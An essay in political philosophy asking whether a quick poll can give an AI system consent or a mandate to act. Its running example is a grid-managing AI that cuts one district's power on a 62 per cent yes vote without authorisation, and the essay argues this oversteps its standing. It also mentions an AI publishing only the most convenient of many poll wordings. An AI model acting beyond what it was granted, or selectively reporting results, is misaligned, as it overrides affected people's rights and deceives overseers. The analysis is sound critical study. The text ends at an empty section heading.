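# Whether a brief preference poll gives an AI a mandate or consent to act

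## The two questions: what people want and who may act

A preference poll asks many people a question and counts how many favour each answer. Governments, companies and researchers have used such polls for decades. An AI system can now run one by itself, in minutes and at almost no cost, and act on the result before anyone has looked at it. If a majority answers yes, the system has some evidence about what those people want. Whether it also has a right to act is a question for moral and political philosophy. Writers in that field have proposed that such a right could come from consent, the consent of a group, an electoral mandate or democratic legitimacy.

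Take a city whose AI system runs the power grid. The system asks 2,000 residents whether it should cut power to one district on the hottest afternoons to prevent a city-wide blackout. 744 say yes, 456 say no, and 800 never reply. The yes answers make up 62 per cent of the replies and about 37 per cent of the residents asked. The system starts the cuts. This is a brief poll, meaning that many people answer one or a few short questions in minutes, without prior discussion, and nobody has set a rule on what the result will bind.

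The epistemic question is whether the poll shows what the residents want. Answering it requires evidence about who responded, what they took the wording to mean, and whether the 800 who stayed silent think differently. The question of authority is whether the poll entitles the system to act. That depends on what rights the people in the district hold, who in the city may override them, and whether 744 people pressing "yes" can change either.

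Real grid operators often have a legal power to disconnect customers in an emergency. If the city had already given the system that power, the cuts might be permissible whatever the residents answered. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) make this point about automated decisions in general in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*. A company that screens job applicants by algorithm may already have its power to hire from a legitimate government's laws, and a new justification is needed where automation changes that power or who holds it. We therefore assume that the grid system has no such permission and that the 744 answers are its only basis for acting.

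Knowing what people want and being entitled to act on it can come apart in both directions, as four everyday cases show.

| | Entitled to act | Not entitled to act |
|---|---|---|
| **Wishes known** | Maria signs an order for a garage to repaint her car blue, and the garage does it. | A friend knows that Maria wants her car repainted blue. She has never asked him to do it, and he repaints it while she is away. |
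| **Wishes unclear** | A mayor wins an election fought over housing and must then decide on a tram line. The law gives the mayor that decision, and nobody knows what the voters think of trams. | A stranger repaints a parked car with no idea whether its owner would like it. |

The friend may be right about the colour, and Maria may even be pleased when she sees the car, but it would still make sense for her to tell him that he should have asked. The mayor's office, by contrast, includes the power to decide on the tram line, whether or not anyone has measured opinion about it.

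Criminal law has a stricter version of the friend's case. Thorburn (2008), in *Justifications, Powers, and Authority*, points out that police officers may ordinarily search a home only after a justice of the peace has granted a warrant. A search without one is generally unjustified in law, even if the justice would have granted it. A medical example is closer to the power grid case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes hypothetical patients who refuse a treatment even though a highly reliable algorithm predicts that patients like them will be glad to have had it. Under present rules, the refusal would stand, and philosophers disagree about why.

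It is unclear both whether the poll put the grid system in the top row of the table and whether it put the system in the left-hand column.

### The terms

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". A resident who prefers a local cut to a city-wide blackout has compared those two outcomes, but her answer doesn't show how she would rank a third, such as paying factories to close for the afternoon. Her ranking is a value judgement, but it is a fact that she holds it, and a poll can report that fact correctly or incorrectly. The fact alone doesn't give anyone permission to act, so anyone who thinks that a preference licenses action needs a further argument.

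Consent is an act or decision by which a person waives a right and so permits someone to do what would otherwise wrong them. In *Consent*, Dougherty (2021) describes it as releasing other people from duties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informed consent, one person consents to another person's doing a particular thing to them, under a particular description. A householder who lets the electricity company switch off her air conditioner between two and four has not consented to its switching off her refrigerator. Theorists disagree about whether consent is a state of mind, an outward act or some mixture of the two, and the answer affects whether tapping "yes" could count as consent.

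Informed consent, the standard in medicine and medical research, is consent that a competent person gives voluntarily, having been told enough about what they are permitting and having understood it. Group consent is a decision that counts as permission from a whole group even though not every member agreed. For example, the owners of a block of flats may give group consent to replacing the roof by voting for it under the building's rules.

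Authorisation means giving someone a right to act, which the giver must hold or be entitled to confer. Consent is one way to authorise, but a limited one because, as Thorburn observes, it concerns power over our own affairs. Parents who approve an operation on their child are deciding about someone else's affairs, as is a ship's captain who orders the crew to throw passengers' property overboard to save the ship. The captain's decision makes the crew's act lawful. Many of the residents who received the grid question presumably live outside the district that would lose power, so a yes from them is at least partly a view about other people's electricity.

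A person or body has standing when it is entitled to do something, whether or not doing it would be good. A prison official who punishes an offender before the court has passed sentence lacks standing, and in Thorburn's account the law treats that official as a vigilante even if the court later orders the same punishment. Writers on government use the word in the same way. *Legitimacy*, in the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy, describes political legitimacy as a matter of a ruling organisation's standing to exercise its authority and power.

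Legitimacy is the moral right to make and carry out decisions for others. Social scientists often use the word to mean the public's belief that a ruler or institution has that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces this usage to the sociologist Max Weber and distinguishes it from the moral one. "Perceived legitimacy" is the clearer name for the belief.

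Perceived legitimacy can differ widely from actual legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt note that the public thought Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron were upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. They expect the gap to be wider with automated systems, partly because computation looks objective and how the systems work is often a trade secret. A survey in which nine residents in ten trusted the grid system would therefore measure only its perceived legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt also separate legitimacy from accuracy, fairness and efficiency. On their view, even if the system chose the cut that did the least harm, someone could still reasonably ask why it was entitled to choose.

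A mandate is a claim that voters have instructed or empowered an office-holder to carry out a particular policy. In his lecture *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1988) takes his statement of the theory from another political scientist, Stanley Kelley. According to this theory, elections carry messages about policy that are specific enough to direct the winner, and the winner must treat some of them as commands. Dahl thought most claims to a mandate were a myth.

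### Polls, elections and referendums

In Dahl's analysis, an election gives the winner constitutional and legal authority and also conveys information, at least about which candidate the largest number of voters put first. An opinion survey confers no authority, but it often conveys much more information, since an interviewer can ask people for their reasons. Dahl reads Kelley as saying that elections are for choosing a president and surveys are for finding out what the voters had in mind. Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 on 50.9 per cent of the vote, with all the powers of the office, while scholars were still working out how many of his voters had wanted his policies and how many had wanted to be rid of Jimmy Carter.

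A referendum looks much more like the grid poll, because people vote on an issue directly. Its effect depends on rules made beforehand. The ACE Project's *Location of the referendum in the institutional framework*, part of a reference source on running elections, calls a referendum binding if the government or other responsible authority must implement the result, and advisory if it need not. The constitution, or the decision that calls the vote, must specify which it is. An advisory result may still be politically hard to ignore, but the ACE Project distinguishes that pressure from legal effect.

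Britain held a referendum with a legally binding result in 2011 and one without in 2016. The 2011 vote was on whether to change the system for electing Parliament. The Act that set it up already contained the new system, and required the minister to bring that system into force if voters approved it and to repeal it if they did not. The Act behind the 2016 vote on leaving the European Union specified no consequence for either answer. When the government proposed to begin withdrawal on the strength of the result, opponents went to court, and the UK Supreme Court ruled by eight to three that ministers first needed an Act of Parliament (Fairclough 2017, *New Judgment*). The court reasoned that the effect of any referendum depends on the statute that authorises it, and that until Parliament acted, the force of the 2016 vote was "political rather than legal". Some ministers had said before the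 vote that it would be decisive, but the court held that such announcements were statements of political intention and did not make law.

Voters in the UK's 2011 and 2016 referendums marked their ballot papers in much the same way, but Parliament had made different decisions beforehand about the legal effect of the result. The grid poll had no comparable decision behind it.

Rules set in advance also define what counts as winning. According to the ACE Project, some countries treat a result as binding only above a set turnout, some require support from a minimum share of the whole electorate, and some require a majority both overall and in a set proportion of local areas. The 744 yes answers would pass under a simple majority of replies but fail under a rule that required half of everyone who received the question. The result is unknown under a rule that required a separate majority in the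 affected district, because nobody counted that district's answers separately. The city chose none of these rules in advance.

Even a formal vote with a lopsided result can leave it partly unclear what people want. On 19 October 2026, voters in the Canadian province of Alberta chose between remaining a province and having their government start the process required for a later, binding referendum on separation. The vote was non-binding, and about 76 per cent chose to remain, by the unofficial count in NetNewsLedger's *Alberta Referendum Results* (2026). It is less clear what the other 24 per cent wanted. According to KJZZ's *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026), Prime Minister Mark Carney said that many of them did not necessarily want independence, and some voters said they had backed a further referendum to show their frustration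 with the federal government. A separatist leader took the same votes as proof that at least a quarter of Albertans think the province deserves better treatment.

All these exercises differ from a mini-public, in which a small group chosen by lot to resemble the population hears evidence and deliberates before giving a view. The grid example involved many residents, who had only a few minutes to think.

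### Why the question is live

AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now write and run software, send messages and spend money on people's behalf. This delegation can transfer power as well as work. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. When judges began to consult it, its developer, Northpointe, gained an influence over detention that had belonged to the state.

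Developers also use short expressions of preference to build these systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people typically compare two answers from a model and pick the better one, and the developer trains the model towards the kind of answer they pick. Each choice takes moments, and the person making it seldom knows what later behaviour it will encourage. An agent already in use may rely on as little as a single tap on "approve".

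Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want the public to have far more say than this. They note that a small number of people still make most of the consequential design choices, and they examine each stage of an AI system's development to find points where those affected could decide together. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision, but deny that democratic government is only a matter of adding up preferences. The earliest point on their list is authorisation, which settles whether anyone should build and deploy an AI system in a given setting at all. The grid poll came well after that point, and gave residents a choice about one district's electricity but not about whether an AI system should be deciding on power cuts.

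## What a brief poll can show about what people want

This section treats the grid poll only as a measurement and sets aside the question of authority for now. The poll drew 744 yes answers and 456 noes from 2,000 residents, so 62 per cent of the answers were yes. Pollsters know a good deal about how far such a figure can differ from what people want. The margin of error they publish with their results covers only chance differences in who ends up in the sample, which is the smallest of the grid poll's problems.

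### Who answered

If the 1,200 people who replied were a random sample of the city, the share of them who supported the cuts would still differ slightly from the city's by chance. For a share *p* among *n* replies, the typical size of this error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 1.4 percentage points when *p* is 0.62 and *n* is 1,200. About 95 in 100 samples land within 1.96 times that distance of the true figure, or 2.7 points, so support in the whole city would very probably lie between 59 and 65 per cent.

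Real polls tend to have more error than the formula predicts. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely American voters, has a margin of error of 4.2 points, while the formula gives 3.1. The institute counted some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matched the population on age, education and other traits, and this weighting usually widens the margin. It also recruited through web panels that people choose to join, and the formula doesn't cover the error from that self-selection.

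The 800 residents who never replied matter far more than sampling error. If all of them oppose the cuts, support among the 2,000 people asked is 37 per cent, and if all of them are in favour, it is 77 per cent. Those extremes are unlikely, but supporters would still be a minority of the people asked if fewer than 256 of the 800, about a third, agreed with the cuts, and the replies don't show how many do.

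Asking more people doesn't narrow the range if the same proportion stays silent. Polling two million residents would almost eliminate sampling error, but the range would still run from 37 to 77 per cent. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* sent out millions of postcards about the presidential election and predicted from the replies that Alf Landon would win 55.4 per cent of the vote. Landon took less than 40 per cent and lost to Franklin Roosevelt, as the textbook chapter *The Politics of Public Opinion* recounts.

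Weighting can partly correct for uneven response rates. If too few old people reply, the system can count each old person's answer more heavily. But this works only for traits the system knows about, and only if the old people who replied think like those who didn't. People who were at work when the message came, have no smartphone, or ignore anything sent by an AI system may differ from those who replied in ways that census data doesn't record.

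### Answers without opinions

Even if all 2,000 had replied, some would have had no view on the matter until they were asked. The political scientist Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) examined this problem using a panel of American voters interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had tossed a coin. Converse estimated from roll-call votes that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have held their position.

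Converse also found that people's answers from 1956 predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had changed their minds gradually, the 1958 answers should have been the better guide. He concluded that the pattern fitted only one plausible model, in which some people hold a view that never changes and everyone else answers at random. The fit was nearly perfect on a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power, and Converse estimated that less than 20 per cent of the electorate had a real view on that question. The other questions fitted less well, and he supposed that a small number of people had really changed their minds on those.

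In this model, 13 in 20 means that six people have fixed views and 14 are guessing, seven of whom happen to repeat themselves. If the 1,200 repliers in the grid poll divide in the same way, 360 have a settled view and 840 are guessing. What the 744 yes answers then mean depends on how the guessers lean:

| How the 840 guessers split | Yes answers from guessers | Yes answers from the 360 with settled views |
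|---|---|---|
| 50 yes, 50 no in every 100 | 420 | 324 (90 per cent) |
| 60 yes, 40 no in every 100 | 504 | 240 (67 per cent) |
| 70 yes, 30 no in every 100 | 588 | 156 (43 per cent) |

A lean of 70 to 30 seems possible when the question mentions preventing a city-wide blackout. In that case, most people with a real opinion oppose the cuts.

Converse checked whether bad questions could explain the unstable answers he found. People who had raised a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers about it, so the questions seem to have worked for anyone who cared about them. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 reanalysis of the same interviews, rejected the conclusion that only 20 to 30 per cent of Americans had true attitudes, partly because a person who has an attitude can still give different answers over time. That seems right. A resident who dislikes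 blackouts and also dislikes singling out one district might answer differently on Tuesday and on Friday without guessing on either day, but the system would have recorded only one of her answers.

George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people for their opinion of the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which did not exist. In a series of surveys on this and other fictitious or unknown laws, between 20 and 40 per cent of respondents offered a view, according to HuffPost. When the researchers in one experiment let people say they hadn't thought much about the issue, the share with an opinion on the act fell from 24 to 4 per cent. The grid poll had no such option, and the only way to express no opinion was to ignore the message.

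In 2013 HuffPost and the polling firm YouGov repeated the question with an "unsure" option, and 15 per cent gave a view. They then told one group that President Obama wanted to repeal the act and another that Republicans in Congress did. In the group told about Obama, 39 per cent of Republicans and 3 per cent of Democrats opposed repeal. In the other group, 4 per cent of Republicans and 28 per cent of Democrats did.

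So people who know nothing about a subject don't all answer at random. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, reached the same conclusion in Britain, where 15 per cent of respondents took a side on a fictitious Monetary Control Bill and 11 per cent on a fictitious Agricultural Trade Bill. People worked out what the bill was probably about and answered according to their party loyalties. Those who said they were interested in politics were more likely to do this, while those who scored well on a short knowledge quiz were somewhat less likely to.

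When the subject is real, people can also answer a broader question than the one they were asked. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes an experiment that compared attitudes to data centres, warehouses, landfills and nuclear power plants. The researchers concluded that people weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities, but that their answers about data centres were judgements of the AI industry. Some of the 456 residents who said no to the grid system may likewise have been objecting to any AI system running the grid.

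### Wording and order

Even when people do have an opinion, their answers can depend on the wording the pollster chooses. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans that presented AI's effect on the environment as either positive or negative. The positive message lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidising its adoption, although neither message changed what a regulation would do.

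The gaps are much larger when a change in wording also changes the facts in the question. Morris (2026), in *How you word a poll question can have a large impact*, found that 45 per cent of Americans supported an "amnesty" for people who had entered the country illegally and 76 per cent supported a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants. The second question covered only people who had lived in the country for ten years, paid taxes and passed a background check, though Morris attributes the difference entirely to wording. A voter could consistently oppose the amnesty and support the path to citizenship. Neither figure measures the share of Americans who want to legalise undocumented immigrants.

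Opinion doesn't always shift this much when the question changes. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. The choice of question could change the reported support by up to 19 points, but a majority favoured oversight in all eight versions.

The order of questions and answer options can matter too. In some experiments people choose an option more often when it comes first, in others when it comes last, and in others the order makes no difference. In Sturgis and Smith's study, self-described interest in politics was more strongly linked to giving opinions on fictitious bills when interviewers asked about that interest first, perhaps because people who had just called themselves interested felt obliged to have a view. The grid system might similarly affect residents' answers if it asked whether they remember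 the last blackout before asking about the cuts.

An AI system that can run a poll in minutes can also run it in 20 wordings. If it publishes only the most convenient result, it has more or less chosen that result itself. The city can learn how firm the opinion is if the system publishes all 20.

### Wishes, preferences and policy choices

Weissberg (2001), in *Why Policymakers Should Ignore Public Opinion Polls*, argues that even a poll with no technical faults would be a poor guide to policy. He distinguishes three things that people might express. A wish is for something that nobody can deliver, such as a world without pollution. A preference, in his narrower use of the word, is for something that a government could legally and affordably do. A policy choice is one an official faces when money spent on one programme is no longer available for another, the plan might fail, and the official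 may have to settle for the next best option. Weissberg argues that polls collect wishes and preferences, which politicians then treat as policy choices.

His example is about American federal health spending, which was $336.6 billion in 1996. Ms A believes the government spends $100 billion and wants it to spend three times as much, so she tells the pollster "increase". Mr B believes it spends $1 trillion and wants to halve that, so he says "reduce". But the $300 billion Ms A wants would be a cut, and the $500 billion Mr B wants would be a large increase, so the pollster records both preferences backwards.

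Including a price in the question helps but may not be enough. A Gallup poll in 1992 asked whether people might pay an extra 200 dollars to fight air pollution. Weissberg multiplied this by the 114 million tax returns filed that year and got 22.8 billion dollars, enough by his reckoning to quadruple the Environmental Protection Agency's entire budget. Probably no one who said yes had that in mind, and saying yes to an interviewer didn't commit anyone to paying.

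The grid question gave no price and left out how long the cuts would last, how likely a blackout was without them, and what the district would get in return. A resident might well have said yes if they assumed a blackout was otherwise certain, but no if they learned the chance was one in 50.

People's answers to a poll depend on the alternatives it offers. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57 per cent chose the ban. When the alternative was a data centre with safety rules, 38 per cent chose the identically worded ban. The Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people around the world about AI, found an even wider gap between two questions about AI and government. Of the 1,103 people it surveyed in 69 countries, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than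 their elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like their community to make its decisions, 3.7 per cent picked an AI deciding for them and 49.7 per cent picked an AI that helped them understand the issues while they decided. Two-thirds of the participants were under 35 and all had good internet access, so the exact percentages don't carry over to the world's population. Even so, a developer who had asked only the first question could have taken the 36.6 per cent as support for letting AI make the decisions.

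Weissberg thinks that pollsters can't fix these problems. Researchers have tried giving people play money to divide among public services, and in one study of water quality they gave participants worksheets showing how each option would affect their tax bill. He considers such methods too long, dull and expensive for ordinary polling, and would leave policy choices to elected legislatures.

Even a one-sentence question can ask people to weigh a trade-off. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted AI development to slow down and also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China, which is hard to arrange unless China slows down too. The earlier poll in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) asked voters to pick between the two aims. Eight in ten chose a careful approach to managing the risks, and two in ten chose rapid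 development to stay ahead of countries like China. That is closer to a choice than either answer in the CBS poll, although voters still didn't learn how far behind China a careful approach might leave the United States. An AI system could also take residents through detailed worksheets at little cost, but that would take far longer than a brief poll.

### Adding up the answers

A yes-or-no poll counts every answer equally, however much the outcome matters to each person. One resident may say yes because she would rather not reset her clocks after a blackout, while another says no because he lives in the district and depends on a ventilator at home. Pollsters can ask how strongly people feel or how much they would pay, but people exaggerate, and the rich can offer more money for a mild preference than the poor can for a strong one.

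A stranger difficulty appears once there are three options. Suppose that the city could cut power to the district, pay factories to close for the afternoon, or do nothing and take the risk of a blackout. The 1,200 repliers might rank these options as follows:

| Number of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 372 | Cut power | Take the risk | Pay factories |
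| 456 | Take the risk | Pay factories | Cut power |
| 372 | Pay factories | Cut power | Take the risk |

A resident could reasonably hold any of these rankings. Residents in the top row don't want public money to go to companies, those in the middle row object most to singling out a district, and those in the bottom row want to avoid a blackout in the gentlest way.

If the residents vote on the options in pairs, cutting power beats taking the risk by 744 to 456, the same result the grid system got. Taking the risk beats paying the factories by 828 to 372, and paying the factories beats cutting power by the same margin. Whatever the city does, more than 60 per cent of these residents would prefer one particular alternative. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each resident ranks the options consistently. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

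In a cycle, whoever sets the agenda can decide the outcome. If the city first compares cutting power with taking the risk, and then compares the winner with paying factories, paying factories wins. If it leaves cutting power until last, cutting power wins. The grid system could have obtained a clear majority for cutting power by asking only about that option, even though it would have lost to paying factories by more than two to one. Weissberg notes more generally that a researcher can manufacture a majority by allowing only two answers.

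Cycles are possible but far from inevitable. None can arise if the options lie along a single scale and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The AI Policy Institute's survey compared three options and found no cycle. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards for advanced AI to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8, standards to a ban by 66 to 21, and a ban to no regulation by 63 to 17. The majority's order is therefore standards, then a ban, then no regulation. The ban, as worded in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), would have made it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe. A pollster could have reported that most voters wanted this ban by comparing it only with no regulation, or that hardly anyone did by comparing it only with standards.

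### The case for trusting the majority

Several of these problems concern individuals, and a poll might measure public opinion well even if it measures each person's opinion badly. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro made this case in *The Rational Public* (1992), using half a century of American polls that repeated the same questions. They found that aggregate opinion was mostly stable, and that when it moved, it usually did so in an understandable direction after events or new information. Individual answers may be unstable, as Converse found, but if as many people shift towards yes as towards no, the errors largely cancel. In the top row of the table of guessers, where the 840 split evenly, the poll understates the size of the majority among people with settled views but gets its direction right.

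Polling on AI in 2026 gives their argument some support. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in June and July that 68 per cent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, the same as in the spring. Opposition to a local data centre rose 12 points to 61 per cent over the same four months. Random answers would be unlikely to stay the same on the general question while changing so much on the one about people's own neighbourhoods.

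But Page and Shapiro's argument depends on errors that point in different directions. In HuffPost's experiment, Obama's name pushed members of the same party the same way, and a misleading question does this to everyone who answers it. Repeating such a question every month would produce stable but wrong answers. The evidence for aggregate stability also comes from questions that pollsters had asked many times, often on subjects in the news for years, whereas the grid system asked a new question once.

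Condorcet gave a more mathematical defence, now known as the jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has the same chance *p* of choosing the correct one. If *p* is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

If three voters are each right 55 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.55³, or about 0.166, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 0.408. The majority is therefore right about 57 per cent of the time, hardly better than one voter. With 101 voters it is right about 84 per cent of the time, and with 1,001 voters about 99.9 per cent. A majority of 1,001 voters is wrong only if fewer than 501 of them are right, which is unlikely because the average is 551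 and chance rarely moves the total by more than 30 or so.

By the same arithmetic, the majority is less reliable than a single voter if *p* is below one half. With 1,001 voters who are each right 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The arithmetic also assumes that voters judge independently. If everyone takes their answer from the same news report, the majority is exactly as reliable as the report.

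Part of the grid system's question, whether the cuts would prevent a blackout, has a correct answer. If residents were slightly better than chance at judging this, a majority of them would be an excellent guide, though the city's engineers could probably answer it faster. But when someone across town wants the cuts and someone in the district doesn't, neither is mistaken, so there is no probability of being correct to put into the formula as *p*. A defender of the theorem could say that the residents were voting on what would be best for the city, and that this has a correct answer too. The defender would then need to argue that such an answer exists, and give some reason to think that people who spent two minutes on the question were more likely than not to find it.

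### The best possible brief poll

A city could run a much better poll than the grid system did. It would draw residents at random and keep calling until nearly all of them had replied. It would tell them how long the cuts would last, how likely a blackout was and what each option would cost them, and it would let them say that they had no opinion. It would vary the wording and the order of the options from resident to resident, and ask everyone to rank all three options and say how much they cared. A few weeks later, it would ask the same people the same questions again, and it would publish the district's answers separately.

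The city would then know, to within a few points, how residents ranked those three options on the information they had, and how many had a view that lasted. It might learn that most people preferred the cuts to the risk of a blackout, that even more would rather pay the factories, and that the district opposed the cuts by three to one. Some of those views might change if people discussed them for a weekend. If nobody had thought of lending batteries to the households that most needed power, the poll would show no support for the idea, even if nearly everyone would have preferred it.

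## Does knowing what people want give permission to act on it?

Suppose the grid system had run a perfect poll. Every resident replied, understood the question and had a settled view, and 62 per cent ranked the power cuts above every alternative. With X standing for the cuts, someone could then argue on the system's behalf:

1. Most of the people affected want X.
2. The system knows this.
3. Anyone who knows that most of the people affected want X may do X.
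4. So the system may do X.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and a perfect poll establishes premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 is a moral claim, which no poll can confirm. Even if every resident told the system they agreed with it, that would show only that they believed it. Since premise 3 covers everyone and every X, a single counterexample refutes it.

### Four counterexamples

A surgeon operating on a patient's sinuses also straightens his nose. She never asked him about it, but she knows he has wanted it for years, and he is delighted when he wakes up. Even though the only person affected wanted the change, she had no permission to make it, because he had agreed only to the sinus operation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual rule in medicine forbids a substantial intervention on a competent adult without consent, even when doctors recommend it and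 mean to help. The patient's wish for a straighter nose wasn't consent, because he hadn't decided to let this surgeon straighten it that day. He might have wanted a second opinion or another month to think.

Suppose a stranger gets hold of your bank card and buys you the bicycle you were about to buy, from the same shop at the same price. You lose nothing, but he had no right to spend your money. Even if you had told your sister she could buy the bicycle with your card, that permission would not have covered him. Similarly, Stone and Mittelstadt think that you aren't entitled to manage an impulsive friend's savings just because you would invest them much better than the friend does.

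In the third case, a crowd sees a man steal a phone, and everyone in it wants him punished. A passer-by locks him in a shed for a month, the sentence a court would have given. The passer-by lacks standing, like the prison official who punishes too early. The thief's lack of consent can't be the whole problem, because courts don't need a thief's consent either.

Finally, suppose nine of the ten households on a street want to turn the tenth household's garden into a playground, so they sign a form and appoint a contractor. The contractor is properly appointed and has the consent of all nine, but they can only give up their own rights, and they have none over the tenth household's garden. Governments can sometimes force an owner to sell, but they do so under laws that set when this can happen and at what price.

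The cases show three separate faults: nobody waived the right, the actor lacked standing, or the right was not the majority's to give away. Each has a different remedy. The patient could have signed a second form, the crowd could have called the police, and the nine households could have offered to buy the garden. Better information about what people want would not have fixed any of these faults. The grid system's perfect poll has all three. District residents who ranked the cuts first did not thereby waive their claim to a supply they pay for, nobody appointed the system to decide, and most of the 62 per cent may live somewhere else.

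A weaker version of premise 3 is plausible. Someone who is already entitled to choose may choose what most people want, and often should. If a council tells its gardener to plant whatever she likes in the park and most residents want tulips, she has a good reason to plant tulips. She could still plant daffodils without wronging anyone, so the residents' preference affects which choice is best but doesn't give her permission to choose.

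### Public acceptance and legitimacy

Premise 3 can seem more plausible than it is because people easily move from thinking that the public accepts a decision-maker to thinking that the decision-maker has a right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt find this move in much of the research on automated decision systems, which use computation to make decisions about people or to help others make them. For example, the technology researcher danah boyd writes that the legitimacy of data comes from a shared belief that the data are sound. Stone and Mittelstadt admit that it is often unclear whether such writers are only studying beliefs, are confusing belief with legitimacy, or think that legitimacy consists of belief. Their criticism is less convincing against Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin, who ask when the public perceives algorithmic decisions as legitimate, a reasonable question to study with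 a survey.

Stone and Mittelstadt object to relying on acceptance because people who believe a system's power is legitimate believe that it meets some standard, and they can be wrong about that. A resident might accept the grid system because she thinks the council approved it. If the council never did, her acceptance rests on a mistake, even if many of her neighbours make the same one. People also become reluctant to re-examine an institution once they depend on it every day, which is a particular worry with electricity. Stone and Mittelstadt still think measuring acceptance is useful, because decision-makers need public support. Campaigners used that need to put pressure on Nike and Apple over sweatshop labour.

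Because Stone and Mittelstadt separate legitimacy from accuracy, they also object to two other arguments. One is that inaccurate predictions undermine a system's legitimacy. The other is that officials who don't understand their own software lose the expertise that justified giving them power. Stone and Mittelstadt draw on the philosopher Seth Lazar, who distinguishes between who holds power, how they use it, and what they use it for. Accuracy and expertise mostly concern how power is used, so they don't explain why Magistrate Smith, rather than an equally careful person called Joe, gets to decide whether a defendant receives bail.

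### Government as a service

Some people think that who holds power matters only because it affects the results. Scott Alexander defends a view close to this in a 2026 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He opposes AI systems taking over against human interests, but thinks that people might do well to put systems that serve those interests in positions of control. He sees the state as a provider of services such as public order and redistribution. He argues that if robots collect rubbish better than people do, cities will eventually let them, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He adds that bad politicians cause deaths, so refusing a better alternative also harms people.

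This is a serious argument for automating government, but it doesn't rescue premise 3. Even rubbish collectors need a contract. If a company began emptying a city's bins unasked and billed everyone, it would have no right to the money, however clean the streets were. In Alexander's example of an AI president, a constitutional amendment first allows an AI to stand, and voters then choose between it and four human candidates. He asks readers whether they would vote for the AI, not whether it could take office because it was ahead in the polls.

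A stricter defender could stop relying on the election and say that good results are enough. Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge the force of this view with the example of laws against murder in apartheid South Africa. The regime was illegitimate, but preventing murder was a good enough reason for it to enforce those laws. By the same reasoning, the grid system might be right to cut the power on a particular afternoon without being entitled to make such decisions. But then the harm prevented would justify the cuts, and would justify them equally if 62 per cent of residents had opposed them. The defender could reply that giving people what they want is the result that counts, but that reply relies on premise 3 again and so faces the same objection from the surgeon example.

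### Raz on authority as a service

The philosopher Joseph Raz developed a more exact account of authority as a service. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz (2006) asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. On his account, an authority should base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. It has authority over them if they would act on those reasons better by following its orders than by relying on their own judgement. They should then let the order replace their own weighing of those reasons, rather than weigh it alongside them.

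Suppose 1,000 households share a transformer that can run 600 air conditioners at once, and each household wants cool air for 60 per cent of the afternoon. If they pick their times at random, an average of 600 machines will be running at any moment, and the load will exceed the limit nearly half the time. If they follow a rota from the grid system, every household gets the same amount of cool air and the load never exceeds the limit. Each household already had a reason to avoid an overload but couldn't act on it effectively alone. On Raz's account, this is a good case for saying they ought to follow the rota.

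Raz also requires that acting on the right reasons be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself. This would presumably rule out orders about whom to marry, and perhaps about the friend's savings. Raz acknowledges that many readers found his account implausible and too thin. In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, the legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz argues that Raz's test doesn't capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. An unelected committee of engineers might pass the test as easily as an elected council, but many people would think the council had a better claim to govern.

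Even if Raz is right, the poll doesn't give the rota its authority. A survey could help the system design the rota by showing when people most want cool air. But his test depends on whether the rota works, not on whether people like it, so a popular rota that overloaded the transformer would fail. His account also concerns orders that people have reason to follow. The system gives no order when it cuts off their electricity, so a defender of the cuts would need a further argument for imposing them.

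### Estlund on wrongful refusal

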